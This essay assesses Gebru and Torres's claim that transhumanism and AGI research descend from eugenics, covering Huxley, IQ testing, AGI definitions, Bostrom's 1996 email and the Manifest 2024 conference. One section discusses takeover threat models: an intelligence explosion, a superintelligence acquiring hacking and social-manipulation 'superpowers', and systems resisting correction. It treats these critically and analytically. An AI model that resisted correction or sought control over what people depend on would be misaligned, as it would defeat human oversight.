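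These men disagreed about politics with one another and with many other eugenicists. Bernal was a communist throughout the 1920s and Haldane became one later, while Huxley favoured a planned society run by experts. In 1935 their friend H. J. Muller, an American geneticist working in Moscow, called eugenics a "hopelessly perverted movement" of race and class prejudice in a book that proposed a socialist eugenics to replace it. Critics who picture eugenics only as a far-right project overlook these people, as do transhumanists who think being on the left clears them of the connection.

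In his 1934 essay "Men Like Ants", the journalist Montgomery Belgion accused Huxley, Haldane and Wells of wanting a central authority to plan everyone's life. He argued that brilliant biologists had no special qualification to say how society should be run. Gebru and Torres make much the same complaint about the founders of AI companies.

### The word before Huxley and the gap after him

Others used the word "transhumanism" before Huxley. Many writers have dated his first use of it to 1927, but Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), credit the historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak with correcting this to 1951. Harrison and Wolyniak also found an earlier author, the Canadian lawyer and philosopher W. D. Lighthall, who used the word in a 1940 paper. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *WD Lighthall*, he apparently took it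 from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and applied it to an idea in the New Testament. A French engineer, Jean Coutrot, had used *transhumanisme* in 1937 to mean a unity among different kinds of humanism. In a 1951 note, Huxley named T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* as his inspiration. Harrison and Wolyniak thought he had probably read Lighthall too, but Dunér points out that they offer no precise evidence.

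The earlier uses of the word prove little either way. A religious philosopher in Montreal using it first does not change what Huxley meant by it, and Gebru and Torres could drop the claim that Huxley was first without weakening their argument. The gap after Huxley's essay is a bigger problem for them. The first issue of *Extropy* appeared more than thirty years after *Transhumanism*, and nobody has shown that Max More learned his philosophy from Huxley.

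Scientists discussed Huxley's proposal for sperm banks at a symposium on human heredity in Ohio in 1965. In 1971 the American writer John David Garcia, who had read Huxley, imagined people merging with machines and called genetic engineering a new "eugenic possibility". Dunér concludes that Huxley's vision spread to a wider circle of futurists, and from them to the transhumanists of the 1980s. She also agrees with another historian that the broader trends would probably have developed the same way if Huxley had never used the word "transhumanism".

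She finds that the later movement kept two of Huxley's central ideas, that people should direct their own evolution and that evolution is speeding up, but changed much else. Huxley thought about the species, while More called the death of the individual the greatest evil. The Extropians promised each reader a better body and a longer life, and asked in their first issue, "Do you want to be an Übermensch?" Huxley also never imagined a posthuman who was not a living organism. This last difference matters most for a critique of artificial intelligence, because Bernal, who thought eugenics was inadequate, is a closer ancestor of the hope for minds in machines.

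### What later transhumanists say about him

Transhumanists disagree about Huxley's place in their history. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Julian Huxley* counts him among the intellectual founders of its tradition. Nick Bostrom credits him with the word "transhumanism" and says little about his ideas. More thinks Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophy. Natasha Vita-More, another early transhumanist, calls the supposed connection a "misconception". She and More left Huxley's essay out of *The Transhumanist Reader*, their 2013 anthology of more than forty pieces.

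Some of these denials are self-serving, since people who want their movement to look new and humane have good reason to forget a president of the Eugenics Society. The denials could still be correct. More is the best witness to what he had read in 1988, but he is a less reliable judge of where the ideas in it came from.

When transhumanists address eugenics, they usually reply that it was wrong because the state forced it on people, whereas they want individuals to choose. The movement's jointly written FAQ adds that the history has made them "deeply suspicious of collectively orchestrated change". This difference matters, since most of the people sterilised under eugenic laws had no say. But the historian Alison Bashford has observed that many eugenicists also relied on persuasion and private choice. Huxley's 1962 proposal about donors was voluntary. Rejecting compulsion therefore rules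 out the worst of eugenics, but not everything Huxley supported.

Julian Huxley, a committed eugenicist, helped to create transhumanism and saw it as continuous with his eugenics. Some of his ideas reached the later movement by a route historians can only partly trace, and the movement then changed them. The connection is therefore weaker than Gebru and Torres claim when they say first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, but much stronger than Vita-More suggests by calling it a "misconception".

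### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. Rationalists, for example, admire Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Thomas Bayes was a Presbyterian minister, and his friend Richard Price, also a minister, published the result in 1763 partly because he thought it would help to prove the existence of God. An atheist can still use the theorem, because its proof does not depend on Price's religious motive.

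*Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy and offers the philosopher John Rawls as a test case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an influential defence of equality, Rawls wrote that people choosing fair principles would want their descendants to have the best genetic endowment. Few readers think this discredits the rest of the book. The comparison is less useful to transhumanists, because Rawls's theory would survive without the passage, whereas transhumanism depends on the wish to improve human beings, which it shares with eugenics.

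### When an origin does matter

An origin can sometimes take away a person's reason for a belief. Suppose that Anna believes her room is at 20 degrees because she has read the thermometer, and Ben then shows her that the needle is stuck. The room may well be at 20 degrees, but Anna no longer has any reason to think so. A debunking argument works in the same way. Guy Kahane set out its structure in a 2011 paper on evolution and ethics, which in slightly simplified form runs:

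1. Causal premise: the person believes the claim because of X.
2. Tracking premise: X does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whether or not the claim was true.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is about the believer. The claim may still be true, and someone with other good evidence for it can go on believing it.

Sharon Street had used an argument of this kind in 2006 against the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone values. Natural selection has shaped our values, she argued, by favouring those that helped our ancestors have children. If this process had no connection with independent moral truths, our values would match them only by an extraordinary coincidence. One could reply that selection favoured people who could perceive those truths, but biologists have a simpler explanation, which is that parents who valued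 their children's survival left more descendants. Street concluded that what is valuable depends on what we value, not that nothing matters.

Kahane warned that an argument meant to debunk only an opponent's values can also debunk one's own. Every moral belief has some cause in biology or upbringing, so an argument that rejects one belief merely because it has such a cause would reject them all. Gebru and Torres's belief in equality also has a history, and they would not accept that this history makes it unjustified.

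### Would posthumans be better than humans?

The causal premise holds reasonably well for Huxley. His hope for a higher kind of human being developed alongside his eugenics, and he justified both in similar ways. The premise is weaker for someone who becomes a transhumanist today. That person may never have heard of Huxley and may have come to the view after watching a parent die of dementia.

Whether the tracking premise holds depends on what "better" means. It could mean that posthumans would be worth more than we are. Eugenicists habitually ranked people by worth, but their method was bad because educated professionals drew up the rankings and put people like themselves at the top. Some blamed unemployment on the bad heredity of the unemployed until the Depression put too many people out of work for anyone to believe it. This method would have produced the same ranking whether or not it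 was true. If a transhumanist believes that cleverer beings matter more and has only this tradition to rely on, the argument succeeds.

"Better" could also mean better off. Most people who want to avoid pain or keep their memory did not learn to want this from eugenicists, and they can explain why it is good without ranking anyone. A critic could still deny that a thousand-year life would be good, or object to who would get it, but would have to argue the point directly. Street's view makes debunking harder here, because if what is good for people depends on what they value, the critic cannot object that their values fail to track some further truth.

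### Could misaligned AI kill everyone?

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than the word "eugenics". The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule over people, and Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good also gave warnings before the Extropians did, and none of these warnings relied on a theory of human breeding. The causal premise, that the claim came from X, is therefore false if X is eugenics.

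The argument is stronger if X is the Extropian circle, from which Yudkowsky and many of his readers took their expectation of superhuman machines. To support the tracking premise, a critic would then need a reason to think that this circle would have arrived at the same fear regardless of the evidence. There is some reason to think this about its expectation of how powerful machines would become, since people who longed for superintelligence may have been too quick to believe that someone could build it. But their longing doesn't explain the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky adopted despite his earlier hopes.

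The claim also differs from the one about posthumans because parts of it can be investigated. Researchers can train a system and check whether it pursues the goal they intended and whether it resists correction. Readers can assess the results without trusting Yudkowsky's motives. A sceptic may think that such experiments reveal little about far more capable systems, or that the argument misunderstands intelligence, but neither objection depends on Huxley's views.

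The history does bear on how much weight an outsider should give to agreement among experts. If a hundred AI safety researchers all think catastrophe is likely, but they learned the argument from the same few books and joined the field because they found it convincing, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to a hundred. An outsider should then give less weight to how many researchers agree and examine the argument more closely. The same applies to sceptics who learned their doubts from one another.

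### What else a genealogy can do

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that the history of a value could also support it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he told a partly imaginary story about why any human group would need people to be accurate and sincere. Someone can accept this story and still value truthfulness, perhaps with more confidence. For Williams, a good test of a value is whether people can learn where it came from and still hold it. Transhumanists who read about Huxley and reply that they want only free choices are trying to pass this test. Their reply would be more convincing if they also discussed voluntary eugenics.

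Amia Srinivasan is more doubtful that histories of this kind can show a belief to be unjustified. She argues that someone whose upbringing happened to give them a reliable sense of justice may know that something is unjust, even if they would have thought otherwise had they grown up elsewhere. In a 2019 paper she suggests that critics should spend less time on justification and more on what an idea does, including who gains power when people think in these terms and what would change if they stopped.

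Her question suits Gebru and Torres better than the debunking argument does, because they charge that the eugenicists' prejudices persist among the people trying to build AGI. Torres subtitled the Truthdig series "New Names, Old Ideas". On this reading, the history gives critics a reason to look for those prejudices today, but it doesn't prove they are there.

Dunér gives two examples of old eugenic arguments returning. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer predicted that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived from a chosen donor, because the child would embody their ideals. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. The second example comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that people evolved for life in small groups and may need biomedical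 help to become moral enough for a world with nuclear weapons. Dunér finds their reasoning virtually identical to Huxley's.

These cases support the claim that eugenic arguments have persisted, but they are poor evidence that contempt has persisted, since a person can make Brewer's argument without looking down on anyone. To find contempt, a critic has to examine what people in these movements now say about race, disability and intelligence, and how they treat those they consider less able. If that search turned up nothing unusual, Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society would not substitute for the missing evidence.

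### A pedigree for the critics

At least one opponent has used the same method against Gebru and Torres, tracing the origins of their rhetoric about dangerous utopias. According to this account, the rhetoric began with Catholic and royalist Anglican writers who attacked Calvinists in the early modern period. Romantic reactionaries then used it against the Enlightenment, as did twentieth-century literary movements that disliked both capitalism and socialism. It moved from the right to the left after 1945 and again after 1968, and by the 1990s environmental and anti-globalisation activists had given it its modern form. The account includes its own acronym, made from more than twenty traits, and one reader asked whether it was satire.

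The opponent's attempt to trace Gebru and Torres's rhetoric to the anti-Calvinists is much weaker as history than the case about Huxley. The opponent admits to leaving out the sources and names no one who carried the rhetoric from one group to the other, whereas Huxley's offices, lectures and notes are all on record. The opponent also misdescribes Gebru and Torres, who do not oppose technology or progress as such and recommend that engineers keep building AI systems for particular tasks.

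Even proof that their ideas descend from Huxley's would not refute their arguments. If a royalist bishop had been the first to warn that people who expect paradise will excuse terrible things to reach it, the warning could still be right about an AI company. Torres can't defend the warning by saying its origin is irrelevant without also giving up the use of Huxley to refute transhumanism.

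## Intelligence testing and the definition of AGI

Critics trace AGI to eugenics through the word "intelligence" as well as through the people who want to build it. Their clearest evidence is a citation in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper that a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck posted in March 2023. The team gave an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 problems in mathematics, medicine and law, and asked it to draw a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. They reported that it showed the first "sparks" of AGI. To define intelligence, the first version of the paper quoted Linda Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994), a statement signed by 52 academics.

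### The 1994 statement

Gottfredson, a psychologist, wrote the statement during the uproar over *The Bell Curve*. In that book, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence strongly influences who succeeds in America, and that genes probably help explain why racial groups differ in their average IQ scores. The Pioneer Fund, which eugenicists founded in 1937, had supported some of Gottfredson's research.

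Her statement, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, listed 25 conclusions. The first defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Bubeck's team borrowed this definition. Other conclusions were that the average IQ was about 100 for white Americans and about 85 for Black Americans, and that the tests were not biased against Black Americans. The statement said there was "no definitive answer" as to why the gap existed, but that genetics could be involved.

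Gottfredson sent the text to 131 academics, who could sign it but not revise it. By the deadline 100 had replied, and 48 of them declined to sign. Seven of these said it did not represent the mainstream, eleven did not know whether it did, and thirty had other reasons. The signatures show that many specialists accepted the statement, but they are weak evidence of a consensus on each of its 25 items. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association agreed that IQ tests predict school performance, but it found little direct evidence on whether the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans has a genetic cause, and none that supported one.

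Bjarnason's note *Linda Gottfredson* (12 April 2023) pointed out that Microsoft's definition came from Gottfredson and linked to the Southern Poverty Law Center's profile of her. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say that they told Bubeck about the statement's context and that his team quickly removed the citation and the definition. The revised paper still described AGI as a broad capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The team did not have to rerun any experiments, because it had taken only wording from Gottfredson, not a method of measurement.

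Bender and Hanna argue that removing the citation did not solve the problem. They call discussions of intelligence "race science all the way down" and say the team had no other source to cite. The history of intelligence testing gives their view considerable support, but other definitions of intelligence did exist.

### From Binet's test to *g*

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon devised the first practical intelligence test in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Binet later sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A seven-year-old who could do only what most five-year-olds could do had a mental age of five. Binet did not think the test measured a fixed quantity, and he designed exercises that he hoped would raise children's scores.

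American eugenicists used his test very differently. Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution in New Jersey, used it to identify people he wanted to segregate from society. In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford published a revised test that reported an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Terman hoped that mass testing would help stop "feebleminded" people from having children. Virginia's evidence against Carrie Buck, in the case it brought to establish that its sterilisation law was valid, included a mental age of nine on Terman's test.

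The US Army tested about 1.75 million recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham claimed that their scores proved the superiority of northern Europeans. But some questions were about American brands and baseball players, and immigrants scored better the longer they had lived in the country. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that every test draws on a general factor, *g*, and a factor specific to that test. He was also attracted to eugenics, and in 1912 he and a colleague imagined making a minimum level of *g* a condition for the right to have children. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes how Louis Thurstone responded to Spearman in 1938 with seven separate "primary mental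 abilities", and how later psychologists, including John Carroll in 1993, combined the two approaches by arranging general and specific abilities in a hierarchy.

### What a common factor can show

Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and their scores have the correlations in this table. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

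| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.42 |

Each test's "loading" is the correlation between its scores and *g*. If *g* is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The loading of vocabulary is therefore √(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56), or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Multiplying these loadings in pairs reproduces the whole table. For instance, 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test that *g* accounts for, which is 81% for vocabulary but only 36% for memory. Real scores never fit so neatly, so psychologists look for the loadings that reproduce the correlations most closely.

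In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise even if people did not differ in one underlying power. For example, people might have 100 unrelated abilities that vary equally from person to person, and a test score might be the sum of the abilities the test uses. Vocabulary uses 81 of them, arithmetic 64, puzzles 49 and memory 36. If each test draws its abilities at random, vocabulary and arithmetic will have about 52 in common. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 81 × 64, which is 52 ÷ 72, or 0.72. The correlations for the other pairs also match the table, although nobody in this example has any general ability.

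*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews several criticisms of *g*. One is that factor analysis, the family of methods that includes Spearman's, can show that a common cause of correlated test scores is possible but can't rule out other explanations. A psychologist can accept this and still use *g* as shorthand for the fact that the scores are correlated.

Even if there were a single cause, it need not be genetic. The table could look the same if the thousand people had identical genes but different amounts of schooling, as long as schooling helped with all four tests. To estimate the influence of genes, researchers need other evidence, such as comparisons between identical and fraternal twins. Such evidence is about differences within a group and cannot by itself explain a difference between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined sowing handfuls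 of the same mixed seed in two plots, one with good soil throughout and one with poor soil. Genes would explain why some plants in each plot grew taller than others, but the soil would explain why one plot did better. Gottfredson concedes in her statement that the two kinds of difference may have quite different causes.

### What definitions of AGI take from IQ research

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin adopted it independently a few years later for a book on powerful AI, at the suggestion of the researcher Shane Legg. They wanted to distinguish systems that could adapt to new goals and circumstances from "narrow" ones, such as chess programs. The "general" in AGI did not come from Spearman's *g*, which psychologists use to describe how people differ. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would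 be no *g* to extract, but people could still learn chess, cookery and law.

In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that could apply to any machine. They had collected dozens of earlier definitions, including the one in Gottfredson's statement, and summed up what they took from them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

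Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a limited total reward.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
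- Σ is an instruction to add up the results for every environment in E.

Υ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a three-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. The formula does not refer to human test scores, an average person or *g*.

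*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) relies much more on IQ research. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this standard into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by factor analysis of test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

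| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

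Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, two of the three psychologists the theory is named after, signed the 1994 statement, and Cattell promoted eugenics for much of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, and cite Arthur Jensen for the comparison. Jensen also signed the statement, and had argued since 1969 that genes probably contributed to the gap in IQ between Black and white Americans. The Hendrycks paper gives critics better evidence than "Sparks" does that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has shaped the idea of AGI.

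Yet the scores don't depend on Jensen's views about race, or even on the existence of *g*. Decathlon events can be added into a total without proving that a single ability underlies both javelin throwing and the 1,500 metres. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights themselves and concede that other weights would be reasonable. They warn that a model could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it could not store new memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

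Some researchers look for something like *g* in machines. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac start from the positive correlations among human test scores and ask whether similar correlations among models indicate general intelligence or only achievement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this research found that the capabilities of AI systems are highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. A general factor among models may therefore reflect how much their makers spent, a cause very different from heredity.

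OpenAI's charter does not rely on *g* either, because it defines AGI by economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard with many unrelated skills. The definition proved too vague for a contract under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that the two companies had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI, and in April 2026 they appear to have dropped the clause.

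Definitions of AGI differ so much that experts can reach opposite conclusions about similar systems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who think today's AI is already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

### The values in the word "intelligence"

In "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave describes how Western thinkers used claims of superior intelligence to justify men's rule over women and Europeans' rule over colonised peoples. He suggests that this history still affects how people think about AI, since someone who has absorbed the idea that the most intelligent should rule may readily assume that a superintelligent machine would take over. In the encyclopedia article "Artificial Intelligence" (2026), Bender likewise objects that attempts to define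 AI tend to rely on a concept of human intelligence "based on race science".

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a broader argument that does not depend on this ancestry. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like "healthy", it both describes and evaluates. Any definition of AGI therefore includes judgements about what is worth doing. The definition in OpenAI's charter leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a parent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it achieves its goals, however pointless, but a definition could instead require the agent to judge whether its goals are worth pursuing.

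Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sympathise with much of the criticism of AGI, but they warn that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating the concept as more uniform than it is. The range of definitions supports their warning, because the history of IQ counts against some definitions more than others. It counts against Hendrycks and colleagues' choice of abilities more than against Legg and Hutter's formula, and hardly at all against the definition in OpenAI's charter.

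### Whether AI risk depends on general intelligence

People who worry about AI often reply that their arguments need only capability at particular tasks. This reply works well for some dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "pandemic AI" as one that can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and say such a system could arrive before AGI. The definition does not mention intelligence, so anyone who doubts this danger has to argue about biology and laboratories.

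I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is a harder test. Good began with a machine that surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, but the argument can start from a single skill:

1. Engineers build a system that does AI research better than people do.
2. The system builds a successor that is better still at AI research, and the successor does the same.
3. The process ends in systems that far surpass people at nearly everything.

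The first two steps do not require general intelligence. Researchers can compare systems by how much each one speeds up building the next, as they might compare two engineers. It is not known whether successors would keep getting better, which depends on computing power and how hard the remaining problems are.

The third step needs more support. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale, because otherwise no single quantity could grow exponentially. If skill at AI research did not bring other skills, the process could produce a system that was brilliant at engineering AI but poor at persuading people or planning a military campaign. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, so progress in one ability doesn't guarantee progress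 in another.

Nick Bostrom denies that a superintelligence must have "general" intelligence. In *Superintelligence* he lists separate "superpowers", including hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and argues that a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the others as it needed them. His argument replaces a single scale of intelligence with a claim about engineering, that a system that excelled at AI research could build whatever abilities it lacked. This is plausible for hacking, which a system can practise quickly on a computer, but less certain for skills that require slow experiments or long experience of other people.

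Cave's point applies to the inference from greater ability to a takeover. Good's condition that the machine be docile implies that greater ability alone does not make it dangerous. Someone who fears a takeover also has to explain why the system would act against people and how it would gain control of the things they depend on. Cave's history is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who skips this explanation, but it does not refute the explanation itself.

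## The Bostrom email, the Manifest conference and links to the far right

Gebru and Torres claim that the attitudes behind first-wave eugenics are, in a phrase Jaiswal quotes, "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". Critics who make this charge often cite an email Nick Bostrom wrote as a student and the 2024 Manifest conference in Berkeley. They also point to neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement with some early readers among rationalists.

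It matters what each person did. Someone who says that Black people are less intelligent by nature endorses race science, and someone who knowingly gives such a speaker a platform tolerates it, but a person who attended the same conference may have done neither.

### Bostrom's message to the Extropians

In 1996, some members of the Extropian mailing list were arguing about offensive ways of expressing things. Bostrom, then 23, wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style. As an example, he gave the sentence that Black people are "more stupid" than white people, and said that he liked it and thought it was true. He said that, from what he had read, Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he might be wrong about the facts. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quotes the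 message at length.

He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He added that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness was admirable on the list but could harm a person's reputation elsewhere.

The slur shocked readers most in 2023, but Bostrom had used it to express a hatred he said he did not feel. In the email he did endorse the claim that the groups differ in intelligence, though he did not say whether he thought the cause was genetic.

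### What the apology withdrew

Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023 because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archive. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine history of Bostrom's Oxford institute, names Torres as the person who found the email.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom "completely" repudiated the message and said he had apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it. He also said it did not accurately represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with the email itself, where he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. He said that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He left it to people who knew more to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He rejected eugenics "as the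 term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Bostrom's own field. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI 2023) objected that he had left a genetic explanation open without acknowledging the harm this does. Its directors wrote that they were not experts on the subject either, but that even a quick look at the research showed a consensus that the causes are environmental. This criticism is fair, because a person who lacks expertise can still report what the experts think, and Bostrom chose not to. He doesn't endorse race science in the apology, but he treats its central claim as a question he need not answer.

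Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* drew attention to Bostrom's published scholarly work, in which he listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's future. He meant that less intelligent people might have more children until the species became "less brainy". He added that this might never happen, partly because genetic engineering could let parents have more intelligent children. The passage does not mention race, but it repeats a fear that first-wave eugenicists held. It is better evidence of continuity with them than an email he wrote as a student, because he offered it as a serious argument and did not withdraw it in his apology.

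### How effective altruists divided

On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "reprehensible" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. Commenters on the forum post that carried the statement, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023), argued about whether effective altruists believe this.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, said that effective altruists do not hold it as a principle that all people count equally. In his view, they weigh people about equally because human minds seem to differ little in their capacity for things such as happiness and suffering. He wrote that the movement would face a real moral dilemma if human populations turned out to differ a great deal in these capacities, but he expected any differences to be small and not to match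 racist stereotypes.

Amber Dawn, another forum user, replied that "counting equally" means that one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's. A hospital might treat a young patient before an old one because the young patient has more years to lose, and still value both equally. On her view, no discovery about intelligence could lower anyone's moral standing, whereas on Habryka's, equality depends partly on facts about people's minds. This difference matters more to the charge of eugenics than the tone of Bostrom's apology, since eugenicists also thought that facts about people's minds determined their worth. Forum users were split, giving Habryka's comment 177 points and Dawn's 187. Hashim later apologised for the statement's imprecision and said the Centre had meant "counting equally" in Dawn's sense.

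Habiba Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, called the apology defensive and said that Bostrom had ignored what people once did with such ideas, including the American sterilisations. A Black Nigerian commenter disagreed with her and wrote that his opinion of Bostrom had risen slightly because Bostrom had not pretended to hold more acceptable views. Someone else asked whether one man's sense of integrity was worth the hurt to Black effective altruists and the damage to the movement's work.

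Banu's post received 231 points, according to *Bostrom apology*, an EA Forum list of posts on the affair. A call in March for Bostrom to resign as director received 91, according to a copy of the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement. These scores are a poor guide to opinion because established users' votes count for more and only people who follow an argument tend to vote on it. Commenters in *Does it matter that some EAs think black people are stupider*, a forum discussion of the same question, agreed that a representative survey would be useful, since a handful of comments cannot show what "many" effective altruists believe.

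### Oxford's inquiry and the end of the institute

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated the email. On 10 August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, according to an extract that he added to the apology. He returned to work. The university did not defend the email, and the philosophy faculty had already rejected both the views in it and the language.

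The university closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Future of Humanity Institute (2024), the institute's closing statement, attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds" and says the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before Bostrom's email came to light. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Some people connected the closure to the email, but the date of the freeze counts against this.

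Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that when he asked about the email, officials said it had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. Former staff described years of friction, including 308 emails to get one small grant paid. Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg on the institute's "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". The scandal may have made the institute harder to save, since Bostrom could not contact his colleagues while he was suspended. But nobody has produced evidence that Oxford closed it because of racism or because the university rejected longtermism.

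### Manifest 2024

Manifest is an annual festival about prediction markets. Manifold, a prediction market company, holds it at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that Habryka's Lightcone operates. In June 2024 the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston about the venue and its guests. According to Quillette (2024), a rebuttal by someone who attended, the article alleged that Sam Bankman-Fried's money had helped to buy Lighthaven and that "TESCREAL" conferences there had given a platform to racists and eugenicists.

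The best-documented case was Richard Hanania, a political writer. In August 2023 HuffPost revealed that he had written for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym about a decade earlier, and he disowned those articles. The Guardian also named Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who defends liberal eugenics, and the physicist Steve Hsu. These cases differ greatly. In *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*, Bentham's Bulldog (2024) complained that the article's only charge against Hsu was that people had protested against him.

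The Guardian corrected at least one error, and Habryka disputed its account of the money. He said Lightcone had received about $4 million in FTX grants and spent nearly all of it before FTX collapsed, and that another $1 million was a deposit Lightcone had never owned. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* was frustrated that effective altruists and rationalists talked almost entirely about such mistakes when nobody had refuted the claim about the speakers.

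A pseudonymous attendee made the same point in more detail. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) calls the Guardian article flawed but agrees that the event "platformed a lot of problematic people". Across Manifest and a related event called LessOnline, the attendee counted eight special guests whom they associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a euphemism for race science. The attendee also described people who tested strangers with hints before saying anything openly racist. Anyone can check the public guest list, but the conversations are harder to verify because the attendee feared that specific examples would reveal who they were.

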